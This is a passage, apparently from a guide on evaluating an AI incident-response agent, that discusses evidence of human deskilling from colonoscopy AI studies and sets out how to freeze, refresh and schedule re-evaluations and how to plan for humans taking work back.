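The best-known evidence that people get worse at unaided work after using AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can become cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for spotting adenomas in late 2021. The centres used the tool on some days and not on others. In examinations without AI, the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) in the three months before the tool arrived to 22.4% (145 of 648) in the three months after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

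With the tool switched on, the rate in the later period was 25.3%. That is about three points higher than for unaided doctors in the same months, but about three points lower than for the same doctors before they had the tool. Neither difference is statistically significant, but the AI's estimated effect changes from positive to negative depending on the baseline. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some randomised trials may have overstated the benefit of AI because its use had already weakened their control groups. Engineers who handle held-out incidents are in the same position as those control groups.

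The fall has other possible explanations. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Osmani, one of the experts quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), suggests that doctors may have been rushed or tired, and doubts that people with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months. The patients also differed between the two periods, although the fall remained after adjustment for age and sex. Rates fell furthest at the two centres where they had initially been highest, as would be expected if those initial rates were high partly by chance.

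A later trial found no lasting loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The table gives the share of examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
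|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate changed significantly between the first period and the last. However, the confidence interval for experienced doctors includes a fall of about five points, and the less experienced ones had up to two years in which to improve anyway. Pedersen and colleagues also studied doctors who had stopped using AI, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Both results could be right if people search less carefully while they have a tool to rely on and recover when it is gone. An organisation that keeps its agent running is closer to the Polish conditions.

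The October 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* classes the Polish result as a signal, not a demonstrated effect. In a letter about the study, also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may simply redirect their attention to tasks the AI does not do. They consider this safe if hospitals measure performance with and without AI separately and schedule regular practice with the AI off. In a reply printed with the letter, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori say their study was meant to generate hypotheses and call for trials to establish whether the effect is real.

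Engineers have the same worry about incident response. Someone who no longer traces routine faults may be slower to recognise an unusual one. This is plausible, but very little data supports it. The figures from Microsoft, Anthropic and Cognition cited earlier describe the agent, or the agent and people together, not how well their engineers diagnose faults without it.

An organisation can take its own measurements with planted faults, but it needs many. Detecting a fall from 88% to 78% takes about 220 unaided diagnoses in each period, or 22 each from ten engineers. A small team may need a year to collect that many. The exercises also give the engineers practice, which may partly prevent the decline the exercises are meant to measure.

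Average human accuracy can fall without anyone losing a skill, because new engineers may never have worked without the agent, so it is useful to report results for long-serving engineers separately. Today's engineers are the right baseline for deciding who should take an incident tomorrow, but the engineers the organisation would have had without the agent are a better baseline for judging whether adopting it was a good idea. Their accuracy has to be estimated from services where the agent does not work.

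### What to freeze and what to refresh

Some parts of the evaluation must stay fixed, or nobody can tell whether a changed score reflects a changed agent. The organisation should freeze the scoring rule, the definitions of an incident and a resolution, the version of any model judge, and a set of planted faults that neither the agent nor its developers can see. If the vendor allows it, the organisation should also keep the previous version of the agent and run it on new incidents.

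Suppose version 1 scored 80% last year and version 2 scores 79% this year. If version 1 scores 74% on this year's incidents, version 2 is five points better and the incidents have become harder.

Other parts go out of date. The adjudicated sample of incidents, the case-mix weights, the correction for the judge's errors, the human baseline and any estimates of how likely responders are to take each action all need fresh data. Some planted faults should be new each year, because the systems change and old faults may enter a model's training data.

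Hospital studies give some idea of how often to repeat an evaluation. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* reports that an unchanged model's AUROC fell from 0.852 in 2019 to 0.799 in 2024, while its error in predicting how many beds would be needed roughly quadrupled. Tracking only the AUROC would have missed most of this decline. Retraining monthly was not significantly worse than retraining weekly. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, retraining every six months did as well as retraining every three, and the unchanged model deteriorated mainly between 2020 and 2022. These models are much simpler than an incident agent, and the studies tested retraining, not re-evaluation. But they suggest that very frequent checks add little when conditions are stable, and that a fixed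 timetable should allow for extra checks when conditions change suddenly.

A reasonable schedule would be:

| When | What to do |
|---|---|
| Every month | Calculate coverage and case mix, and adjudicate a small random sample of the incidents the agent closed |
| Every quarter | Recheck the model judge against human verdicts, and have engineers diagnose planted faults unaided |
| Every year | Repeat the full comparison on held-out incidents, and replace some of the planted faults |
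| Before a new model, tool or permission goes live | Run the old and new versions on the frozen faults and on current incidents in shadow mode |

Some changes, such as a large drop in human label coverage, should prompt a new comparison before the annual one is due. Coverage has fallen too far if the remaining human labels no longer give the planned margin of error, or if a common kind of incident has gone a whole quarter without a human label.

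The evaluator can account for a change in case mix by reweighting the last evaluation's results to the current proportions. Suppose the agent was right on 92% of routine incidents and 45% of novel ones, while engineers were right on 90% and 50%. If 20% of incidents are novel, the agent is 0.6 percentage points more accurate overall, but if 30% are novel, it is 0.1 points less accurate. When reweighting reverses which is more accurate, or changes the gap by more than the organisation considers important, the old comparison no longer supports the decision based on it.

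The evaluation needs repeating when engineers' accuracy on held-out incidents or planted faults falls by more than chance would explain. A rise in accuracy matters too, because an agent that used to outperform the engineers may no longer do so. High turnover among engineers is another good reason to measure again.

Most of these measures vary by chance from month to month. With ten independent checks, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, at least one will go off in about 40% of months when nothing has changed. An alarm should therefore be investigated before anyone retrains the agent. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends the same order for hospital laboratories. It also recommends setting warning and stop thresholds in advance, recording every version, and planning how to return to the previous one.

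If the fault isn't limited to the latest version of the agent, going back to an earlier version may not be enough, and people have to take the work back. They may not have time for all of it. For example, an agent may handle 900 incidents a month when the engineers on call have time for only 300. The organisation should decide in advance which 300 the engineers would take first, and include those kinds of incident when they practise working without the agent.
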